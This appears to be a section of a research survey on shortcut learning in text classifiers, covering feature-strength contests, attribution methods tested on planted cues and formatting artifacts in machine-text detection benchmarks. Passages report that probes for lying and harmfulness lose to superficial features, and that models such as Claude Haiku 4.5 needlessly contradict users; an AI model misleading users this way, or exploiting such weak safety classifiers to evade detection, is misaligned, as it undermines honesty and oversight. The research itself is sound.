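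All the main contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, in three ways. The first was to fine-tune the whole model to read a passage and answer X or Y. The second was a linear probe on the model's activations averaged over the passage. The third was a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For each contest between features A and B, the researchers averaged the log-odds in favour of A over the two test cells. They found that one number per feature, its *strength* *s*, predicts this margin *D* fairly well:

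$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle. When the researchers fitted the strengths without one pair, they correctly predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

The language of the text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a problem for classifiers meant to detect them. One classifier was trained to separate emotional falsehoods from sober truths. It was then given a sober passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It classified the passage with the sober truths at odds of about 270 to 1. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness was a stronger feature after fine-tuning, and the other safety features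 improved less.

For the averaging probe, a short calculation explains who wins. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline *b*, plus or minus half a vector *u* for its language and half a vector *v* for code. Spanish code then sits at *b* + (*u* + *v*)/2 and English prose at *b* − (*u* + *v*)/2. A simple probe points from one to the other, along *u* + *v*, with its threshold at *b*. Spanish prose sits at *b* + (*u* − *v*)/2, so its score is

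$$(u+v)\cdot\frac{u-v}{2} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2}{2}.$$

When language moves the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. This result is exact only for the simplest kind of probe and for features whose effects add together, but the measured strengths followed it closely.

Fine-tuned models were less predictable. Their ranking of the features had a correlation of only 0.63 with the averaging probe's, though the last-token probe agreed better with them. Small inserted marks, such as a stock opening or a single emoji, affected the fine-tuned models far more than the activations suggested. The researchers couldn't determine the cause, but a likely one is that averaging over a passage dilutes a mark that takes up a few tokens, while a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to it. If so, boilerplate is a bigger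 risk for fine-tuned classifiers, and properties of the whole text, such as its language, are a bigger risk for averaging probes.

Fine-tuned models were also easier to correct. When the prompt named the feature to classify by, they usually shifted towards that feature, whereas the averaging probe barely changed. Making the losing feature more extreme, for instance by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, reversed only one of the 663 probe contests.

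When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. In one pair, the model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The general ranking of features was similar in four other models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning and at least 0.98 for probes. However, an AI system ran most of the experiments, and the researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though they give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

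### Would another kind of classifier avoid the shortcut?

All these classifiers learned to predict a label from a text, which makes them *discriminative*. A *generative* classifier learns how likely each text is, given a label, and then picks the label that makes the text most likely, after allowing for how common each label is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The naive Bayes classifier for the newsgroups was a generative classifier. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that modern versions resist shortcuts. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a header gives it the label, but a generative one has to model the entire text, including the content. Of the five benchmarks they tested, only CivilComments was text. In it, a classifier has to recognise toxic comments and may use mentions of religion, race or gender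 as a shortcut. The generative classifier had a higher *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue a classifier handles worst, at 61.4% against 53.3% for the standard discriminative one. Its average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite when they planted a cue. They had a language model rewrite film-review sentences in the style of Gen Z slang or of Shakespeare, keeping the sentiment. In training, positive sentences were mostly slang and negative ones mostly Shakespearean, in proportions from 50/50 up to 90/10, and in testing the styles were random. At 90/10, the worst-group accuracy of BERT, the discriminative model, was about 0.27. For GPT-2 used as a generative classifier it was close to zero. A model that simply couldn't read Shakespearean English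 would have done badly on both positive and negative sentences in that style, so the collapse where style and sentiment conflicted points to the shortcut. (The overall accuracy they give, about 0.90 for both models, can't come from a test with evenly mixed styles, because one group in four at zero would cap it at 0.75.)

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in other ways, including how they were pretrained, so Kasa and colleagues also compared small networks of nearly equal size on artificial numerical data, with a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network again had the lower worst-group accuracy. Kasa and colleagues accept the premise of Li and colleagues that a generative classifier has to model everything about the text, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. They argue that such a classifier also has to model the style, and so assigns a low probability to a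 positive Shakespearean sentence.

The two papers report conflicting results on CivilComments. With large models trained from scratch, Kasa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 0.367 for generative GPT-2 and 0.422 for BERT. One possible reason for the conflict is that Li and colleagues' generative classifier labelled more comments toxic, which would catch more of the difficult toxic ones and lower the average accuracy. A low worst-group accuracy can also mislead. The smallest generative GPT-2 scored 0.000, with an overall accuracy of 0.886 and a weighted F1 of 0.833. A classifier that labels every comment harmless would get exactly these scores, so the zero doesn't show whether the model relied on identity words.

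How a model predicts the label may matter more than whether it is called generative. Kasa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on texts with the label at the end and had it predict only the label. The large version of this model scored 0.540 on the worst group, better than both BERT and the purely generative GPT-2. Generative text classifiers do seem vulnerable to planted style cues, at least when the cue is strong, but the CivilComments results don't settle the question either way.

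### Are the cues in real data this strong?

Experiments with planted cues show that models use them, but not how often such cues occur outside experiments. Odds ratios allow a rough comparison of how strong planted and natural cues are. The 90/10 split between slang and Shakespeare has an odds ratio of 81, and in the 37-feature contests the link between feature and label was perfect. The word "never" in MNLI is a far weaker cue, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but "(Reuters)" in ISOT has an odds ratio of roughly 300,000 by Verma's counts. Boilerplate from a single source can therefore be as strong as planted cues, while wording in a dataset with mixed sources is usually much weaker.

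Even a few counterexamples in the training data can help a model learn the intended feature. In the feature contests, the researchers added passages from the test cells, labelled by the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of these passages, not their share of the data. Adding one whole test cell to training was enough for the model to get the remaining cell right in 69% of cases. This tended to fail when the unwanted feature was much stronger, mostly in contests involving safety features such as lying. Large natural datasets often contain some counterexamples by accident, so experiments with a perfect correlation probably exaggerate the usual risk.

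Some direct evidence comes from the data used to turn language models into assistants. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers assemble these data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that each set has its own accidental patterns. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the question had apparently triggered the habit of correcting the user.

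One search tool composes prompts from descriptions such as "the query is in Russian", scores the replies for a chosen fault, and reuses the descriptions that worked best. When the fault was unwarranted contradiction of the user, 85% of the final prompts produced it in Tülu 3, an open model, and 9% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see such faults far less often, because the search selects for prompts that cause them. The faults mostly persisted when the prompts were reworded, so they didn't depend on one exact phrase.

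People outside the companies can only guess which cue causes a fault in the commercial models, because they can't inspect the training data. Tülu 3's data are public, and Murray and colleagues traced many of the model's faults to patterns in its supervised fine-tuning examples. Many of those patterns still affected the model after the reinforcement learning that followed.

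## Testing attribution methods on cues planted in advance

When the training data are secret or too large to search, attribution is another way to look for a cue, but different methods can score the same text very differently. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to one prediction by a sentiment classifier in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the text, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on famous names would not know which method to trust.

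An attribution method's scores are hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows which parts of the text the model relies on. Researchers can get around this by planting a cue in the training data and checking that the model relies on it. A good method should then give the cue a high score.

### Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients

*Occlusion* removes one part of the input, or replaces it with a neutral token, and records how far the prediction falls. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for the text *x*, the score of part *i* is

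$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i).$$

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Imagine starting from an empty text and adding its parts one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in the prediction at the moment that part arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

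Here *N* is the set of all *d* parts, *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the parts in *S* are present, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those parts arrive before *i*. The values add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. An exact calculation needs 2^*d* outputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so researchers use approximations, most under the name SHAP. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to masked variants of the input, as LIME does, but weights the variants so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

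*Integrated gradients* needs access to the inside of the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change. The gradient at the text itself can mislead, because the output of a confident classifier may have levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). Moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a *baseline* *x′*, an input that stands for missing information, to the actual input:

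$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, this gives 0.993, the full rise. For text, the baseline might be a row of zeros, padding tokens or mask tokens. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

### When a header and a footer each suffice

Suppose a document has a header and a footer, and either is enough for the classifier to assign it to class A. Write *h* = 1 if the header is present and *t* = 1 if the footer is, so the output is *f* = max(*h*, *t*). When both are present, the output is 1, and deleting either one leaves it at 1 because the other remains. Occlusion therefore gives both a score of 0, even though they are the only features the classifier uses.

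The Shapley calculation averages each cue's contribution over the two orders in which the header and footer can be added. If the header is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the footer adds nothing. If the footer is added first, the reverse is true. The header and footer therefore each receive an attribution of 1/2.

Integrated gradients requires a smooth function, so we can replace max(*h*, *t*) with *h* + *t* − *ht*, which has the same value whenever *h* and *t* are 0 or 1. Its gradient with respect to *h* is 1 − *t*. This gradient equals 1 − α along the straight line from a baseline with neither header nor footer to an input with both, and its average is again 1/2.

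An equal split doesn't reveal how the two parts work together, though. If the classifier needed both the header and the footer, so that *f* = *ht*, their scores would be the same:

| Method | Either one suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline with neither | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

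Stripping the headers when cleaning a dataset disables a shortcut that requires both headers and footers, but if either is enough, the classifier still uses the footers.

Attributions also depend on the baseline. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each variable from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂ from the baseline (1, 0), even though the model and input are the same. The second baseline already includes *x*₁, so the calculation measures only the effect of changing *x*₂.

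### Nonsense words in ordinary datasets

Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that did not occur in the original texts. They used three datasets: SST-2, which consists of short extracts from film reviews, the much longer reviews in IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. Each dataset grew by 20% through added examples whose labels followed one of three rules:

- *Single token*: one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
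- *Token in context*: those tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post about the same work, uses "zeroa" and "onea" as the tokens. For the two rules that need more than one token, the researchers also put single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

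To check that the models had learned the rules, they tested them on sets where every example contained the cue. Models trained on data with the planted cue were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The planted tokens were therefore both necessary and sufficient for the high score. For a cue of k tokens, an attribution method's precision is the share of its k top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue.

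The table gives precision on SST-2 for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text token by token. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector at each token, and "gradient × input" multiplies that vector by the token's embedding.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
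| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT, though other researchers had dismissed it because it can't show which class a token favours. For the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens. Gradient × input worked fairly well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Testing a method on a single-token cue would also have been a poor guide to how well it finds two tokens. Longer texts made the task harder, and on IMDB the LSTM score for gradient × input with a token in context fell to 0.35.

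Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. With BERT on IMDB reviews, integrated gradients found a single-token cue with a precision of 0.99 when the baseline was mask tokens, 0.59 when it was zeros and 0.28 when it was padding. On SST-2, however, padding did slightly better than mask tokens for the same kind of cue. Raising the number of steps between the baseline and the input from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

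Averaging the numbers in the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered precision for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* used the averaged version, and Bastings and colleagues believe this is why that version found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

The rankings come from one training run per condition, so small differences between methods may be noise, but the differences between BERT and the LSTM are too large and consistent to be noise. The recommendation to use gradient length applies to BERT classifiers and short word patterns, and there is little reason to extend it to other models without repeating the test.

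### Actor names and the attention heads that respond to them

A nonsense token that determines the label is an unusually clean cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural one. They took two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews and replaced some actors' names, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify the sentiment.

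The cue occurred in only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews but had a large effect. With the original names, the classifier correctly labeled 84.1% of positive test reviews and 69.9% of negative ones. Putting the "bad" actor into the positive reviews lowered accuracy on them to 54.3%, and putting the "good" actor into the negative ones lowered it to 33.4%. When the cue occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabeled every review with a conflicting actor. Even when an actor appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and only 80% of those were in one class, a conflicting name lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

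To see how the name affected the answer, the researchers used *path patching*. They ran the model on a review with the planted actor and on a copy with a neutral name of the same length. They then repeated the first run with one component's activations replaced by those from the second, and measured how much the answer changed. A few *attention heads* in the last layers had the largest direct effect. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and these copied it from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. These heads relied on earlier processing of the name, especially in the first layer.

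Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision, referring to its position in the text, since the heads act late in the network. GPT-2 processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the information the heads take from the actor's name cannot depend on anything later in the review. This account is incomplete, because transplanting only the activations along this route into reviews with a neutral name reproduced a little over half of the bad actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones.

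Their attribution method, *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA), follows the same route backwards. It first selects the set *H* of heads whose output clearly favours one label over the other. For each token *i*, it then calculates

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{\,l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}\right), \qquad \mathrm{LD}(z) = z \cdot (w_A - w_B).$$

The vector *x* is the model's representation of token *i* just before layer *l*, and the matrix *W* turns it into what head *h* would copy from that token. LD measures how much the result favours label A over label B, using the vectors *w* that the model uses to score the two answers. The attention weight *A* is the share of the head's attention at the final position *T* that goes to token *i*. A token therefore scores high if it carries evidence for a label and the head attends to it.

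The researchers took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the bad actor and one with a random name. They measured how well each method's score on the name separated the two versions. HTA and LIME had similar AUCs, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA also left a wider gap between the two sets of scores relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. HTA needs one run of the model per text, while LIME used 3,000. This comparison is more lenient than the one by Bastings and colleagues because it looks only at the name and doesn't show whether the name would have stood out among the other words.

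Switching off the heads that HTA identifies gives better evidence that they are the right ones. The average accuracy loss from a conflicting actor fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only actor names, and warn that HTA may mislead when a model processes a text properly. The model may form its prediction at the final full stop, which would then get a high score without being a cue. Anyone using HTA to look for punctuation shortcuts would need to rule this out.

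### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In the tests on text, the researchers knew which tokens to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when a user does not know the cue. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as using the cue if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as ignoring it if the model assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

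For the tag, the score measures how closely each attribution map resembles an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and 0.5 to 0.7 means they are moderately similar. Each cell gives the score for a model that used the tag, then the score for one that ignored it. Both models were given images with the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
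|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both in models that used it and in models that didn't. On the dog photographs, the two kinds of model scored almost the same, and with plain gradients the model that ignored the tag scored higher. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave the highest scores for both kinds of model. Sarpong and Commey note that its maps also fail a basic check, because they barely change when researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. The method may be highlighting whatever is conspicuous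 in the image.

All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) also planted cues, so they knew the correct attributions, and found several deficiencies in saliency maps and attention scores (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*).

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier. Some were warned about possible cues. For models that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction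 depends on a concept the user has defined with examples.

The workers in the newsgroup study by Ribeiro and colleagues did better without any warning, but they were judging words, which are easier to interpret than a bright patch on an X-ray. A high attribution score on a line break may also be harder to interpret than one on a word.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain information about whether a model uses a planted cue, even when people can't see that information. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that used it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier, in place of a human user, to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested the classifier on explanations from 60 models it had not seen. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 means it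 did no better than chance.

With integrated gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on a dataset of flat shapes and at least 0.98 on one of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it stayed that high even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it, and a person looking at those maps would see nothing wrong.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy task with simulated explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for resemblance to the ideal map, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps, while the classifier's accuracy on the noise was 0.51. The criticism seems fair for simple images, but false alarms remain a problem because Adebayo and colleagues scored models that used the tag and models that ignored it on the same scale and found little difference.

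A developer with one suspect model couldn't repeat the reply's method, because its classifier learned from dozens of models known to use exactly this cue. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. The two groups of models also had different training data, so the classifier may have recognised some other trace of that difference. Together, the two papers suggest that attribution maps contain information about shortcuts, but that people can't reliably read it without a hypothesis to test.

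### Attribution as a guide to edits

Attribution can also suggest which word drives a prediction, and editing that word can test the suggestion. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used attribution scores to choose a word, changed it and checked whether the prediction flipped. They tested four small classifiers on film reviews, news topics and software issue reports. A language model rewrote the text to remove or weaken the chosen word, for example by replacing "superb" with "good". Two automatic checks then rejected rewrites that changed the meaning or read unnaturally.

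The checks were needed because most deletions that changed a prediction failed them. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring word from film reviews, DistilBERT's prediction changed in 17.6% of cases, but only 1.7% of the edits both changed the prediction and passed the checks. Human judges accepted 19.3% of the deletions as fluent and true to the original label, compared with 74.1% of the language model's rewrites.

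Chen and Besenk report that their approach found 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler edits. Most of that gain came from having a language model do the rewriting. When the model rewrote a word chosen by occlusion, their best attribution method, 4.63% of the edits produced a verified failure, compared with 3.91% when the word was chosen at random. The difference is statistically reliable, but attribution made the search only slightly more efficient.

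It did find a familiar cue. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Other examples are less convincing as shortcuts. Some classifiers stopped recognising a bug report without the word "bug", but that word is reasonable evidence for the label. Chen and Besenk also say that the failures they found show a reliance on formatting, but all the examples they discuss are words.

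### Cues that belong to no single token

Bastings and colleagues planted words partly because token scores are well suited to showing them. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights. Many formatting cues are even harder to spot this way because they are spread over the whole text.

Suppose a text has 50 line breaks, each of which adds 0.01 to the probability of class A. Together they add 0.5, but their individual scores are so low that a content word worth 0.05 ranks above every one of them. Now suppose the classifier only checks whether there are more than ten. Removing any one of the 50 changes nothing, so occlusion gives them all a score of 0, as it did with the header and the footer. Length is worse, because every token contributes to it and none represents it. (Some tokenizers discard line breaks altogether, and then there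 is no token to score and nothing for the model to use.)

One remedy is to group all the line breaks and remove them together. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses a similar grouping for classifiers that read an image along with a text, dividing the credit between the image, the text and their interaction. In tests with planted cues, its method flagged every case where the classifier followed a cue in the image, with no false alarms on the inputs without shortcuts. But someone has to choose the groups, and they would need to suspect line breaks already to group them.

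Adding up scores over many texts requires less foresight, and Filippova and Ebert propose it as a way to find patterns more automatically. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes a comparable approach to images, dividing them into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance and comparing different models' rankings across a whole dataset. In text, adding up the scores for each type of token could show that line breaks matter consistently even if they never have the highest score in any single document.

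Adding up token scores doesn't help when the cue is an absence, such as a missing signature, because an absent token has no score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar weakness when they scored a language model's internal features. The scores located inserted sentiment with an AUC of 0.792, but deleted sentiment with an AUC of only 0.520.

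Removing formatting can also create a text unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output on that text may be weak evidence of how it classifies normal ones. To address this, researchers sometimes remove the high-scoring parts from the training data too and retrain. But the new model can then learn other cues, as Verma's did when trained without the Reuters dateline.

In other cases the edited text looks like a normal example of the other class. In some of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's collections, deleting the line breaks from a human abstract gives it the layout of a machine-written one. A baseline without line breaks then compares one class's layout with the other's, so it isn't neutral. A baseline with an average number of line breaks would give a different score for the same text and classifier.

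## Line breaks in benchmarks for detecting machine-written text

Attribution is poorly suited to line breaks, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy looked for them by counting and then by editing. They examined ten collections of scientific texts used to train and test detectors of machine-written text. Each collection contains human and machine-written documents of the same kind, which may be abstracts, introductions or peer reviews. The best system in one 2024 competition was 97.5% accurate, and GPABench2's creators reported more than 99.9% on their collection of abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found such high scores suspicious because language models had been improving, which should have made their writing harder to detect. Detectors had been improving too, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a problem, but in three of the ten collections line breaks did distinguish the machine-written texts from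 the human ones.

### Where the line breaks came from

Six of the ten collections belong to one family. The first, M4, contains human-written peer reviews and abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, along with machine-written versions of both. The data for the SemEval-2024 competition builds on M4, and the data for COLING-2025 extends the SemEval data with text from newer language models. Each later release reused human texts from the one before, along with their formatting.

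The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files. Their median line is 76 characters long, which fits the old convention of 80-column screens. The machine-written abstracts came directly from a language-model API with no line wrapping, so their median line is about 480 characters long.

The human abstracts also contain double spaces. In the SemEval-2024 data, every human abstract has at least one, compared with 2.0% of the machine-written ones. By the formula for the header rule, the rule "double space means human" has an accuracy on balanced data of

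$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 1 - 0.02) = 0.99.$$

Counting line breaks works better than checking whether an abstract has any. Checking for any scores only 67%, because 66% of the machine-written abstracts also have at least one.

In the COLING-2025 data, double spaces had almost disappeared from the human abstracts, with 4.3% containing one, compared with 6.8% of the machine-written abstracts. Line breaks remained in 90.6% of the human abstracts and 26.3% of the machine-written ones. The double-space rule would score 49% on this data and the line-break rule 82%. A detector that had learned the double-space rule from the 2024 data would therefore do no better than chance on the 2025 data, even though both consist of arXiv abstracts.

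In IDMGSP, a collection of paper introductions, the cue is reversed. None of the human-written introductions contain line breaks, but 24% of the machine-written ones do. The direction evidently depends on how the texts were collected rather than on how people or machines write. In another human-versus-AI dataset, the cue is the final punctuation mark instead of line breaks.

### What a classifier can do without reading the words

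The 27 features in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's surface-only classifier also include document length, word length and variety, ten punctuation rates and the rate of LaTeX typesetting commands. A smaller version used only four formatting features: the rates of newlines, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

They then normalised the texts, replacing every line break or run of spaces with one space and every curly quotation mark or long dash with its plain equivalent. This makes the four formatting features useless, so the drop in the 27-feature classifier's score shows how much it depended on them. For comparison, they trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs. The formatting column gives AUC, and the others give macro-F1.

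| Collection | 27 features | 27 features, normalised | 4 formatting features (AUC) | Word counts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024, reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025, reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
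| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, the classifier that used only surface features beat the one that used word counts, mostly because of formatting. Without formatting cues, it fell well below the word-count classifier. GPABench2 and CHEAT, another collection of abstracts, have almost no formatting cues, but their human and machine-written texts are easy to tell apart by their words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the surface classifier's success on these two datasets to average word length.

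On the M4 reviews, the four formatting features alone have an AUC of 0.822, yet normalising lowers the 27-feature score by only 0.005. Other features can presumably replace the formatting features, since document length alone has an AUC of 0.780. As with the Reuters dateline, the original classifier may still have relied on the cue even though the score drops little after retraining.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare the surface-only scores with the competition winners' scores, which were 0.975 accuracy at SemEval-2024 and 0.831 macro-F1 at COLING-2025. The comparison is loose because the winners' scores are for a whole competition track, while the surface-only classifier was trained and tested within one collection at a time.

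### Rewrapping a text without changing a word

These scores describe the data. To find out whether a detector uses the cue, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the formatting of the texts in four steps:

1. *Measure.* For each class in each collection, they recorded a formatting profile θ, consisting of the distribution of line lengths, how often a double space follows a sentence, and the rates of curly quotation marks and long dashes.
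2. *Strip.* They removed the text's own formatting, in the same way as when normalising.
3. *Impose.* They broke the text into lines again, with lengths drawn from the chosen profile, and added double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes at that profile's rates.
4. *Check.* A program confirmed that the letters and digits were unchanged.

The controlled edit gives a machine-written text the human profile, θ_H. The placebo edit gives the same text the machine profile, θ_M. Because the words must stay the same, the method can't test a cue such as average word length.

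The *Artifact Reliance Score* (ARS) counts reversed decisions. Let *T_M* be the machine-written texts that the detector originally recognised, and let *D*(*x*) be its decision on a text *x*, either *H* for human or *M* for machine. Then

$$\mathrm{ARS} = \frac{1}{|T_M|}\sum_{x \in T_M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[D(\mathrm{impose}(x;\theta_H)) = H\bigr].$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so ARS is the share of correct decisions that the edit reverses. The net score is ARS minus the same share for the placebo.

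The net score may exaggerate a detector's reliance on formatting. A detector that recognises only a third of the machine-written texts probably recognises those that already look most machine-like, and rewrapping changes these the most. The score also depends on the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a reversal, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't.

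Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, the *mean score shift*. It uses the detector's score *s*, which runs from 0 for human to 1 for machine, and includes all the machine-written texts 𝓜, whether or not the detector recognised them. They calculate the average fall in the score after each edit and subtract the placebo's fall from the other. The score of the original text appears in both and cancels, leaving

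$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{M}} \bigl[s(\mathrm{impose}(x;\theta_M)) - s(\mathrm{impose}(x;\theta_H))\bigr].$$

The measure thus compares two versions of the same text that differ only in whose formatting they have.

### Three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three detectors that had not been trained on any of the ten collections. Two are RoBERTa models. The HC3 detector was trained on answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions, and OpenAI's detector was trained on GPT-2 output. The third, RADAR, was trained against a paraphrasing model that was trained to evade it. Each detector scored 40,000 texts, consisting of 500 documents per class from each collection, each in four versions (original, stripped, human profile and machine profile).

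Each cell gives the net share of correct decisions reversed, then the mean score shift.

| Collection | HC3 detector | OpenAI's detector | RADAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 0.453 / +0.200 | 0.343 / +0.137 | 0.177 / −0.006 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.579 / +0.267 | 0.230 / +0.121 | 0.054 / −0.019 |
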